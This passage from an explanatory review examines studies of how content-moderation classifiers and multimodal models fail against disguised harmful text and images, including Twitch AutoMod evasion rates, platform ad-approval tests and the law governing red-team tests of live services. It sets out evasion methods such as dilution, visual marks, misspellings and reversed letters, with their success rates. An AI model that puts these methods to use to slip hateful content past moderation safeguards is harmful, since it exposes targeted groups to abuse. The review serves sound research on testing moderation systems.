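These rates cover all the hostile sentences, including those a service missed before they were altered, but the first column shows that such misses explain only a small part of the drop. The effect is much larger than that of any of the fixed image changes. When the attacker could try up to three versions, the success rate reached 100% on some systems. According to the paper's summary, detection was below 1% across the systems evaluated. That is too strong, because four older open classifiers in its appendix still caught 12–16% of the altered texts after three attempts.

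Three older attack programs, including a version of TextFooler, did far worse, getting only 32–33% of hostile sentences past Perspective and about 19% past OpenAI's service. Even these figures may overstate the attacks' success, because Perspective had missed between 6% and 38% of the sentences before they were altered, depending on the type of harm, and the study's definition of evasion doesn't exclude those sentences.

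It is less clear how much of the new attack's success comes from visual perception. On Perspective, mixing the hostile sentence into harmless text without any visual marks gave about 70% evasion, compared with 99% for the best marked version. Dilution therefore accounts for much of the evasion, while the marks let a human reader recover the message. The attack also depends on the formatting a site supports, which differs across Reddit, X, Discord, Stack Overflow and YouTube. A site that strips all formatting would leave attackers with little beyond capital letters. The researchers did not test the attack on any live platform.

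### Messages hidden in pictures

Multimodal models, which take pictures as well as text, should be better at recognising what people see in an image. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Making MLLMs Blind*, tested that idea with 1,700 images containing harmful text disguised in nine ways, including tiny or partly covered lettering, words formed by the shapes in a landscape, and messages split across a visual puzzle. The researchers collected most of the images from the web, generated the rest, and kept only those whose message at least two of three annotators could read.

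The models tested were general models given a moderation prompt, not moderation APIs. GPT-5 classified 98.6% of the images as safe, and Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 84.5% as safe. Four models from the open Qwen3-VL family fell between them, and the largest did barely better than the smallest.

The prompt asked each model to transcribe the text before judging it, so the researchers could distinguish failures to read the text from failures to flag it. GPT-5 found the words in only 0.3% of the landscape images, so it rarely had any text to judge. With puzzles, dense text and messages disguised as everyday objects, Gemini transcribed the harmful text in 64.2% of cases but still passed 83.7% of the images, a problem that better text recognition alone wouldn't fix.

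The success rates cover all 1,700 images, including any whose message a model would pass even in plain print. This matters most for GPT-5, which passed 95.4% of the handwritten messages, while Gemini passed 60.8%. GPT-5 may be worse at reading handwriting, or it may apply the prompt more leniently and pass many of the same messages when they are typed. Testing each message undisguised would have distinguished between these explanations.

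Li and colleagues also tried two fixes. Asking the largest Qwen model to reason through the picture in stages lowered its pass rate from 90.4% to 83.2% but raised wrongful blocks of safe pictures from 1.5% to 4.2%. Training a smaller model on half of the images cut its pass rate on the other half from 95.0% to 13.5% but raised wrongful blocks from 1.6% to 8.2%. The trained model still transcribed the hidden text in only 34.9% of cases, up from 24.8%, and the researchers infer that it had mostly learned what disguised pictures look like. The safe pictures were ordinary ones from the web, so the test didn't measure whether the model would also block harmless hidden text, such as a birthday greeting in a landscape.

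### Blocking too much and too little at once

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) show in *Lost in Moderation* why it would be harmful for a provider to respond to all these results by making its classifier stricter. Between March and August 2024, they sent over five million queries to five text APIs, using four datasets of hateful and harmless English text. They measured how often each service missed hateful text and how often it flagged harmless text, rather than testing disguises.

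The two datasets below differ in how explicit their hate speech is. HateXplain consists of short posts, many with slurs or other explicit language. ToxiGen contains largely machine-written statements that demean a group without slurs.

| Service | Harmless blocked, ToxiGen | Hateful missed, ToxiGen | Harmless blocked, HateXplain | Hateful missed, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
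| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

OpenAI's 33.2% is probably a mistake, since the accuracy that the study gives for the same test implies about 54%.

Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful ToxiGen statements and wrongly blocked over two-fifths of the harmless HateXplain posts. No single threshold could fix both errors, because it gives some harmless posts higher toxicity scores than some hateful ones.

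Hartmann and colleagues traced many of the errors to words that name groups of people. They replaced words for marginalised groups with words for the corresponding majority and compared the scores, which amounts to a metamorphic test. The word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than its counterpart, on a scale from 0 to 1. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. The services also blocked people arguing against hatred or reclaiming a slur.

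Hateful text that avoids such words tends to go undetected, especially if it contains positive words. This may partly explain why mixing hostile sentences into reviews worked so well for Yang and colleagues, whose harmless text came from reviews with the highest possible rating.

Few of these errors involve deliberate disguise. Two of the researchers classified a sample of the missed items by cause. Unusual spellings made up 0–3% of the causes they recorded for each service, while implicit hatred made up 19–28%. Because ordinary benchmarks like these contain so few disguises, a service could do well on them and still fail badly against someone trying to evade it.

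### What an API test leaves out

Researchers testing a moderation API have to choose settings that a customer would normally choose. Yang and colleagues blocked anything scoring 0.5 or more on services that return a score, and Hartmann and colleagues used the highest score among the categories that fitted each dataset. A real customer might use one category and ignore the rest. Yang and colleagues also tried other thresholds on their altered texts, but none helped much without making the classifier much less accurate overall. Customers often have little guidance on choosing a threshold. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective came with detailed advice on interpreting scores, but most other providers left interpretation to the customer.

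Jigsaw advises against full automation, but none of these studies passed altered items on to moderators or waited for users to report them. Those stages could matter a lot for the attack by Yang and colleagues, because 92% of attentive readers recognise the message and so could report it.

An API test also leaves out the conversation around a post and the sender's history. Hosseini and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a site could temporarily block users whose posts repeatedly fail, which would most hinder alterations that seldom work. Someone who uploaded all 1,000 inverted images to a site using OpenAI's service would get about 162 through only if the site kept accepting uploads from the account despite about 838 rejections.

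These results may also be out of date, because providers can change a model without announcing it. Several of the providers that Hartmann and colleagues tested disclosed no model version. The researchers got consistent results when they repeated their main experiments a few months later, but that was in 2024, and the systems' weaknesses and strengths may have changed since.

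## What have tests on live platforms found?

Tests on live platforms can cover stages of moderation that an API test leaves out, such as user reports, account checks and suspensions. Most use material that openly breaks the rules, so they measure ordinary enforcement and reveal little about evasion. The main exception is an audit of Twitch, a live-streaming service, in which the researchers also disguised words.

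### Hate speech in a closed Twitch chat

Viewers of a Twitch channel type comments into a chat beside the video. Twitch's automated filter, AutoMod, holds back comments it classifies as unwanted, and whoever runs the channel chooses which kinds to filter and how strictly. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) surveyed 43 large platforms and chose Twitch because it had an adjustable machine-learning filter and they could create channels that nobody else would see.

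The researchers sent over 107,000 English comments from four research datasets into these channels between December 2024 and January 2025. One program posted the comments, another recorded what an ordinary viewer would see, and a third collected AutoMod's record of which comments it held back and why. For the main test, they set all the hate-speech filters to their strictest level.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Hateful comments blocked | Harmless comments blocked |
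|---|---|---|---|
| DynaHate | Written to fool hate-speech classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| SBIC | Social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written, mostly without slurs | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Posts that imply hatred | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

The low figures for ToxiGen and the Implicit Hate Corpus fit Hartmann and colleagues' finding that commercial APIs also tended to miss hatred expressed without slurs. DynaHate is the closest of the four to an adversarial test, although its writers were trying to fool classifiers other than AutoMod. AutoMod blocked DynaHate's harmless comments as often as its hateful ones, which is no better than chance.

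The researchers also sorted hateful comments by target and tested each group with only the matching filter switched on. The table shows the share of each group that the filter blocked.

| Filter | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 22.4% | 44.2% | 2.9% | 10.6% |
| Misogyny | 27.3% | 25.8% | 3.9% | 19.0% |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 17.3% | 20.5% | 6.6% | 12.3% |
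| Sex, sexuality and gender | 32.0% | 25.3% | 5.7% | 17.5% |

The combined figures depend heavily on the mix of comments. The disability filter did best of the four on DynaHate but has the lowest combined rate, presumably because most of its test comments came from ToxiGen. (The paper's text calls race, ethnicity and religion the least-detected category, which doesn't match its own table.)

Moving from the weakest active setting to the strictest raised detection on the Implicit Hate Corpus only from 5.3% to 6.4%, so a lenient setting can't explain these results.

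To find out what AutoMod responds to, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive comments that it had missed, none of which contained a slur. They replaced the name of each group with a slur for that group, and Twitch then blocked all 110. This counterfactual test is the reverse of an evasion test, because the change made the hatred more explicit.

AutoMod also blocked the same kinds of words when they were used harmlessly. Twitch's guidelines allow some otherwise forbidden words when the speaker clearly means them in an empowering or affectionate way. The researchers chose 20 sensitive words and phrases and had GPT-4o use them in educational or supportive sentences. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest. It would block a much smaller share of ordinary harmless chat, because every sentence in this test contained one of the sensitive terms.

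A filter that relies this much on particular words should be easy to evade by disguising them. GPT-4o wrote sentences around 50 sensitive terms, once with the term in plain form and once with each of six disguises. AutoMod blocked every plain version. It blocked 42% of the sentences with a misspelling that kept the sound of the word, 22% with added spaces, 20% with added punctuation, 14% with a mixture of methods, 4% with symbols masking some of the letters, and none with the letters reversed. AutoMod caught a few notorious slurs in every form except reversed.

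These are high success rates for such simple changes, but the test was small and not tightly controlled. GPT-4o wrote a different sentence for each disguise, so the versions differed in more than spelling. It was told to write meaningful sentences rather than hateful ones, so some may not have broken Twitch's rules even without a disguise. Reversed words are also hard for people to read, especially in a fast-moving chat.

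### What only the live service could reveal

Some comments appeared neither in the Twitch chat nor in AutoMod's record. Most contained particular slurs, and Shukla and colleagues infer that Twitch had removed these comments with a list of banned words before they reached AutoMod. Twitch's documentation doesn't mention this stage, and a test of AutoMod alone would have missed it.

The stage seems to protect some groups much more than others. In one test on SBIC and DynaHate, it accounted for 37.4% of detections of hatred toward Black people, but only 6.1% for Jewish people and 8.6% for Muslims.

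Twitch also kept banning the researchers' automated accounts, even though the accounts stayed within its message rate limits, so the researchers had to create about 30. They suspect that anti-fraud systems caused the bans. Someone testing disguised messages at the same rate might trigger those systems too, however weak the text filter is.

When researchers sent AutoMod 100 hateful comments on their own, it blocked 35. It blocked the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless comments, so it apparently judged each comment without considering the conversation around it.

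The closed channels had no human moderators and no viewers who could report a comment, so the audit tested only automated moderation. Shukla and colleagues sent Twitch their findings before publication, but their paper doesn't mention a reply.

### Advertisements withdrawn before publication

An ordinary post usually goes live immediately, but platforms say they review ads before publishing them. A tester can therefore submit an ad that breaks the rules, schedule it for a later date, record the platform's decision and delete the ad before anybody sees it.

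The campaign group Global Witness has used this method in several countries. Its *Irish government must hold Big Tech to account* (2023) reports that Facebook rejected two of ten ads containing violent hatred of LGBTQ+ people, while YouTube and TikTok approved all ten. Ynetnews' *X and Meta approved antisemitic and anti-Muslim content in Germany* describes a similar test that the campaign group Ekō ran before Germany's 2025 election. Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) covers the most recent test, in which 15 ads were submitted to Facebook before the October 2026 presidential election.

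| Test | Ads per platform | Ads approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, February 2023: hate speech | 10 | YouTube 10, TikTok 10, Facebook 8 |
| South Africa, December 2023: hate speech | 40 | Meta 40, TikTok 40, YouTube 40 (21 for limited audiences), X 38 |
| Ireland, 2024: election disinformation | 16 | TikTok 16, YouTube 2, X 0 |
| United States, October 2024: election ads | 8 | TikTok 4, YouTube 4 (none cleared to run), Facebook 1 |
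| Germany, February 2025: hate speech | 10 | X 10, Meta 5 |
| Brazil, August 2026: election disinformation | 15 | Facebook, more than half of the disinformation ads |

The South African test clearly measured ordinary enforcement, since Global Witness describes the ads as neither coded nor difficult to interpret. heise online's *Before the election* likewise describes the German ads as clear examples of extremist hate speech and incitement to violence, with AI-generated pictures of burning synagogues. If a platform approves undisguised calls for violence, advertisers hardly need to disguise them, but the result doesn't show how the platform would handle disguised ones. To measure evasion, a tester would also have to submit disguised versions of the ads that the platform had rejected.

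Unlike an API test, an ad test can show how a platform treats the advertiser as well as the content. In the American test, YouTube approved four ads, then asked for more identification and paused the account when the testers didn't provide it, according to Lincoln Daily News' *TikTok let through disinformation in political ads despite its own ban*. Judging YouTube only on its content decisions would have produced four failures, although none of the ads could have run without that identification.

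Identity checks also seem to have mattered in Cyprus's 2026 election. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) describes research that found at least 2,457 election-related ads on Meta's platforms, despite the company's ban on political advertising in the EU. Meta asked buyers whether an ad was political but didn't check whether the buyers were candidates. Google verified advertisers' identities, which kept most political advertisers out.

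A rejection can also be misleading, because a platform may block an ad without detecting what is wrong with it. In Brazil, Facebook flagged the remaining ads but didn't reject them outright for election disinformation, according to Amnesty International USA's announcement, *Brazil* (2026). Without harmless political ads as controls, such a test can't show whether a filter detected the disinformation or only the political content.

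### How the platforms replied

The companies' main objection is that these tests cover only part of the review process. After the American test, TikTok told Newsday that it had wrongly approved four ads "during the first stage of moderation" and that none had run. Meta made a similar point about the 2023 Irish test, according to the Irish Examiner's *Hateful ‘burn all gays’ ads approved for publication*. Meta agreed that the ads should have failed review, but said the process has several layers, some of which operate after an ad goes live.

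Because testers delete their ads before publication, they can't know whether a later check would have caught them. But ads that did run show that Meta's later checks don't catch everything. The news site Indicator counted at least 11,336 ads on Meta's platforms since February 2026 for tools that use AI to undress people in photographs. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them and took no action against 1,616.

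Speed matters as well, because an ad can reach many people before a platform removes it. *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (The Straits Times, September 2026) reported that the ads had reached more than 29,000 people. Meta had removed about half of them by the start of that month, and removed the rest after the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, shared its findings. A Meta spokesman said that the people behind such ads often change tactics to get around its systems. Such tactics may have helped these ads get through, but the counts can't show how much, because they leave out the ads that Meta blocked.

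Meta has also objected that the tests used too few ads. It told Global Witness in 2022 that the Brazilian tests used "a very small sample of ads" and weren't representative, and it called the 2024 American test "extremely limited in scope".

### The same material as an advertisement and a post

Testers often choose ads partly because Meta says it holds them to an "even stricter" standard than unpaid posts, as PBS reported. If it does, a platform that approves a violating ad would probably allow the same material in a post.

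AI Forensics' *Pay-to-Play* (2025) contradicts that assumption for pornography. The group found over 3,000 pornographic ads that Meta had approved and distributed in the previous year, which users in the EU had seen more than eight million times. It also found that Meta had approved and distributed explicit material as ads but removed identical material when ordinary accounts posted it.

This is another test of ordinary enforcement, since the researchers used the same material in the post and the ad and weren't searching for a way to disguise it. If Meta can detect the picture in a post, poor image recognition probably doesn't explain why the ad passed. An API test of the picture would have returned a single verdict, so it wouldn't have shown the difference between posts and ads.

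AI Forensics concludes that Meta exempts advertisers from rules it applies to other users. But Meta may instead use separate classifiers or different thresholds for ads and ordinary posts, which would look the same from outside. The published summary gives no rate for the paired test, so it shows that moderation of the two can differ but not how often it does.

### Timing removal after a report

A user's report can give a platform information that no classifier could get from the content. X, for instance, allows adult nudity if the people shown have consented, but a picture alone rarely proves consent. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how X responded to reports that consent was missing.

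The researchers generated five nude pictures of women who don't exist and posted each one from ten new accounts, making 50 posts. They waited at least ten days to see whether X would remove anything unprompted. Then they reported the 25 posts from five accounts as copyright infringement and the other 25 as non-consensual nudity.

X removed all 25 posts reported for copyright infringement, in about 20 hours on average and always within 25, and temporarily suspended the five accounts that posted them. Three weeks after the other 25 posts were reported as non-consensual nudity, X had removed none of them and had not penalised the accounts that posted them, although its policy calls for immediate and permanent suspension.

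X removed all the copies of each picture within minutes of one another, so the posts weren't independent, and X may have made five decisions rather than 25. Even so, if X had acted on five of ten cases for reasons unrelated to the type of report, the chance that all five would be in the copyright group would be only 1 in 252.

The two groups differed in other ways too. The researchers filed the copyright reports about a week later and used a longer legal statement in them, because X had asked for more information when they tried a short one. The posts had a median of only seven views. Low exposure limits the harm a live test can do, but X might have acted faster on a popular post if it prioritizes widely seen ones, as Meta does.

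Copyright reports work less well elsewhere. *A Law of One's Own* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that across web hosts, only 4% of reported web addresses came down within 48 hours. American law has also changed since the test on X, and now requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a user's report once they have verified them, as Indicator reported in May 2026. Indicator looked for reporting forms at 16 services but didn't time any removals, so its check doesn't show whether X now acts faster.

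In January and February 2026, the Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested Instagram by reporting 150 accounts and 103 posts through the normal reporting system. The posts were real, so the testers did not have to publish anything harmful. According to Israel National News' *New ADL report reveals*, Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and eight of the posts, and in 20 cases it replied that it lacked the capacity to review the report. Meta responded that its commitment to tackling antisemitism is "unchanged", according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026).

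The League decided which items broke the rules, and Meta may have judged some of them acceptable. The League's researchers saw sellers partly covering Nazi symbols in product photographs to avoid detection. But a low removal rate after a report doesn't measure evasion, because the report has already pointed the platform to the item.

### Why the results are hard to generalise

Meta's complaint about sample size is partly justified. If Ekō's ten ads were a random sample of similar ads, Meta's five approvals would be consistent with a true approval rate from about 19% to 81% (95% confidence interval), and X's ten approvals with any rate above about 69%. That is enough to show a serious problem at X, but not to estimate its size precisely. The testers also chose the ads themselves, so the ads aren't a random sample.

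One decision about an account can also affect all of its ads. Global Witness reported that in the 2024 Irish test, X halted all 16 ads and suspended the account. X may have recognised violations in all 16 ads, or recognised one and blocked the rest along with the account.

It is difficult to tell why an ad passed when the platform hides the score at which it acts. The classifier may have scored the ad as harmless, or only just below that threshold. Shukla and colleagues could investigate this on Twitch because channel owners can set AutoMod's strictness, whereas advertisers can't control how strictly their ads are screened.

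Unannounced updates also make tests from different dates hard to compare. YouTube approved every election disinformation ad in an Indian test in 2024. Global Witness reported that in a British test later that year, YouTube and TikTok rejected all the ads or suspended the accounts. YouTube may have improved its review between the tests, or it may enforce its rules more strictly in Britain.

Running tests at the same time can rule out a system update as the reason for different results. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* describes simultaneous tests in 2022 in which YouTube rejected all the disinformation ads in the United States and approved all of them in Brazil. The ads were very similar, so language or local enforcement is a more likely explanation than a change to the system.

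Facebook's results in Brazil are harder to interpret. Facebook approved all the election disinformation ads in an earlier Global Witness test there and more than half in Amnesty's 2026 test, but the testers and the ads were different. Repeating the original test with the same ads might not show whether Facebook's detection has improved either. Global Witness sends Facebook its findings after each test, so Facebook could block the old ads because it recognises them, without having got better at detecting new ones.

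## When may a live service be tested, and who can give permission?

Operators can cut a live test short. Twitch kept banning the accounts that Shukla and colleagues used, and X suspended the account behind Global Witness's 2024 Irish ad test. Neither company needed to show that the testers had broken a law. A researcher planning a live test should ask separately whether the access would be a crime, whether it would breach a contract, and whether the operator could close the accounts. The answers often differ, and permission that resolves one question may not resolve the others.

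### When is access a crime?

In the United States, the main computer-misuse law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). A person breaks it by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or exceeding authorised access, and thereby obtaining information. A first offence of this kind carries up to one year in prison, according to the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site. The maximum rises to five years if, for example, the person acted for commercial gain or obtained information worth more than $5,000. Courts apply the law to any computer connected to the internet, so it covers every online platform.

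Congress never defined "authorization". Courts long disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms of service made access unauthorised, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023). The Supreme Court resolved much of that disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling 6–3 for Nathan Van Buren, who had searched a government database for personal reasons although his permission covered only work. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, the Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files or folders. Van Buren's reason for searching didn't matter because he had access to the database.

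In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court compared limits on access to gates that are either up or down. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, reads the decision as treating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) as a trespass law, which a person breaks by getting past a closed gate rather than by breaking a promise. Kerr, a law professor, had urged the Court to read the law narrowly, so he had reason to welcome the result. But the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, similarly concludes that the decision appears in many respects to rule out CFAA liability for merely breaking a site's terms.

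This is reassuring for most moderation tests. Someone who posts a disguised insult from an account the platform issued is using access they were given, even if the operator dislikes how they use it. Logging in with a moderator's stolen password to read the classifier's scores is different, because the person was never given that access.

Between those two examples, the law is less clear. A password requirement seems to count as a gate, but in a footnote the Court left open whether a contract or policy could count too. Lower courts have since disagreed with each other. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the data company hiQ kept copying information from public LinkedIn pages after LinkedIn sent a letter telling it to stop. A federal appeals court held that the idea of access "without authorization" doesn't apply to public websites. In Meta's case against the company BrandTotal, a California court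 held that this remains true even if the owner uses technical measures to block particular users. But a Utah court concluded in an unpublished opinion that a person could lack authorisation after ignoring a site's terms and several letters.

Posting usually requires an account, so a tester can't safely rely on court decisions about pages that anyone can read. Bans like those on Twitch add to the uncertainty, because a court might treat a ban as ending access for one account or for the person behind it, and *Van Buren* doesn't settle which.

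The CFAA also makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by sending it information or commands. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A tester who deliberately flooded a service until it stopped working could fall under this provision. The case against a tester who submitted a single disguised post would be much weaker, because the classifier gives a wrong answer but still works as it did before. Still, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, caution that the legal analysis of adversarial attacks on AI models is complicated.

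### What the Justice Department's policy covers

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and work in a way designed to avoid harm. The findings must be used mainly to make such systems or their users safer.

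It is unclear whether a moderation test qualifies under the policy. Many people wouldn't call a classifier's failure to recognise a disguised insult a security flaw, because it doesn't let anyone into a restricted system. HackerOne runs programmes through which other firms invite outsiders to find flaws. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, credits the policy with giving security researchers confidence, but says that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

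Another part of the policy is more useful to moderation testers because it applies whether or not their work counts as security research. Under it, using a pseudonym on a social network that forbids them or creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites isn't enough on its own to justify federal charges. Similarly, in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to use fictitious accounts to test hiring sites for discrimination, and a federal court in Washington, D.C., concluded that breaking the sites' terms in this way wouldn't violate the CFAA.

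These protections have limits. WSGR, a US law firm, pointed out in a 2022 alert that prosecutors could still pursue research they believe has mixed motives, and that a later administration could reverse the policy on its own. Prosecutors may also charge someone who keeps accessing a service after receiving and understanding a clear written demand to stop. A researcher who receives such a demand faces a greater risk of prosecution than one who has only broken the terms of service, even if both run the same test.

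### Why the policy doesn't stop civil suits

The policy binds prosecutors but not companies. Legal experts told Krebs on Security that researchers can't use it as a defence in court and that it doesn't protect them from civil action. WSGR argued that the policy may even increase the risk of a lawsuit because it highlights the government's view that the CFAA technically applies to research.

Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation of the CFAA can sue within two years. A company would most likely have to show losses of at least $5,000 within one year, and "loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage. If a platform's engineers spent $8,000 worth of working time tracing a researcher's test accounts, the platform could try to claim that cost. It would still have to show that the researcher had violated the CFAA, and the Supreme Court's remark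 in *Van Buren* that "loss" concerns technological harms, such as corrupted files, would make the claim harder to win. Even so, the researcher might have to pay a lawyer to contest it.

### The law in the United Kingdom

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence by making a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. *Van Buren* doesn't bind British courts, and the Act has no specific defence for research. Security professionals worry that the Act's broad wording could expose them to prosecution even for legitimate vulnerability research, according to Security Boulevard's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* (2026).

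The government has promised to change this. On 3 December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government would add a defence for researchers who identify and report vulnerabilities within set safeguards (Computing, *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*, 2025). In February 2026 he told Parliament in a written answer that a review of the Act was still under way (Parallel Parliament, *Cybersecurity*, 2026). The next day an opposition spokesman proposed a clause that would have required the government to review the need for a research defence within a year of another bill becoming law (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026).

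The King's Speech in May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, included reform of the Computer Misuse Act. The CyberUp Campaign, which had lobbied for the change for years, welcomed the decision to put it in the National Security Bill, but a spokesperson said the real test was whether the bill would provide a clear and workable defence (*Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*). Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than the defence that researchers had hoped for.

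The promised reform doesn't protect anyone who runs a test before it takes effect. Even the defence that Jarvis described might not help a moderation tester, because it was for people who find and report vulnerabilities. British testers would face the same uncertainty as Americans about whether an insult the system misses counts as a vulnerability.

### When does a test break a contract?

A company can sue for breach of contract without showing that anyone bypassed an access restriction. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, for example, hiQ had done well on the CFAA question in the appeals court, but the trial court found in November 2022 that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors had created false accounts. The case ended the following month with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

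Platforms' terms commonly forbid false identities and unapproved automation, so a tester who registers accounts for invented people and posts through a program may break both rules. The rules apply whether the messages are hateful or harmless, so adding benign controls to the test doesn't prevent a violation.

Testing a moderation API raises different contractual problems. Customers can use their real names, and sending content for classification is the service's intended use. Testing is more likely to conflict with the terms if they forbid customers to probe for weaknesses or bypass safeguards. Researchers seem to give contradictory accounts of what providers allow.

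Jian and colleagues state in the EvoHarmBench paper that the terms of every commercial provider they used permit safety research and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults). But Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere) and found that the terms for popular systems prohibited many of the methods that safety researchers use, such as getting round a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by six of the Longpre paper's authors, reports that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

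The two studies may disagree partly because the EvoHarmBench paper appeared two years later and companies change their terms. OpenAI, for example, extended its protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper. Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear in both studies.

Whether terms allow a test can also depend on what the tester asks each model to do. Longpre and colleagues focused mostly on researchers who make a model produce forbidden material. Jian and colleagues asked the commercial models only to judge whether a text broke the rules, which is closer to ordinary use. They used a DeepSeek model for the more sensitive task of writing evasive text, partly because it was less likely to refuse.

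Permission to do research also doesn't guarantee protection, because a provider might welcome safety research in its terms and still keep the right to decide later that a particular project was misuse. Jian and colleagues don't quote the clauses they relied on, so their general statement is a poor basis for another researcher's test. A researcher needs to read each provider's current terms and, if they are ambiguous, get an answer from the provider in writing.

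### Losing the account

An operator can end a test by closing the tester's account, without suing. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had done so most often. One artist lost several Midjourney accounts after investigating whether the system reproduced copyrighted pictures. The artist quickly lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and Midjourney made it difficult to open new accounts by banning credit cards and email addresses.

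The researchers found an appeals process at only three of the seven developers. They withheld the details of most suspensions to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't judge whether those suspensions were unfair. Their evidence about how suspensions affect research comes from informal discussions among colleagues and leaves out people who avoided the field altogether. Suspensions could therefore deter more research than their account suggests.

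Researchers can lose their accounts even for passive observation. Longpre and colleagues cite Facebook's dispute with the NYU Ad Observatory, whose volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers on the project. It argued that the extension collected data without permission and that Facebook had to protect users' privacy under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. An official at the regulator replied that the settlement didn't stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

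The Observatory's researchers did not post forbidden material or try to fool a classifier. A tester who does both gives an operator a much stronger reason to act, because at first the test looks the same as the behaviour that moderation exists to stop.

Longpre and colleagues distinguish a legal safe harbour, a commitment not to sue people who test in good faith, from a technical one, a commitment not to penalise their accounts. A researcher with only legal protection is safe from a lawsuit but may still be unable to finish the test if the operator suspends their account. Technical protection is harder to provide because the operator has to tell researchers from people who merely claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants in advance, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal and restore accounts they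 had closed by mistake.

If a platform exempts the accounts used in a moderation test from penalties, the test no longer measures one of the defences that evaders face. An agreement could instead let the penalties apply as normal and require the platform to restore the accounts after the test.

### Routes to permission

Some routes let researchers send altered content to a service, while others give access only to data about what the service has already done.

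| Route | Who gives permission | Can the researcher send altered posts? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the operator | The operator | Yes, as agreed | The operator chooses the tester |
| Bug bounty | The operator | Only if moderation failures are in scope | Often limited to security flaws |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Each organisation that adopts it | Yes, on AI systems in scope | Covers only systems the organisation owns or controls |
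| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | A regulator, or the law itself for public data | No, data only | Applies only to very large services |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The law, through a required audit | The auditor may run tests | The platform appoints and pays the auditor |

**A contract** is the most flexible option, because the operator and researcher can name the accounts, dates and kinds of content in advance, and the operator can waive the terms that the test would break. Longpre and colleagues drafted company commitments that could serve as a model. Under these, the company treats the research as authorised under the CFAA, suspends conflicting terms for the research, and makes clear that the work was in good faith if somebody else sues. In return, the researcher stays within scope, protects other people's data, reports flaws promptly and keeps the details confidential for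 an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Relying on the operator's permission makes testing less independent. An operator can refuse critics, choose researchers it already knows, or insist on approving what they publish. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI improved the chance of getting into its programmes. OpenAI also selects the members of its red-teaming network, and some may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop.

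Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and companies often attach a safe harbour to them. Longpre and colleagues found that these safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems, such as getting into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Before relying on a programme, a moderation tester should check that it covers classifier failures, because permission to look for security flaws doesn't authorise sending hundreds of disguised insults to test a filter.

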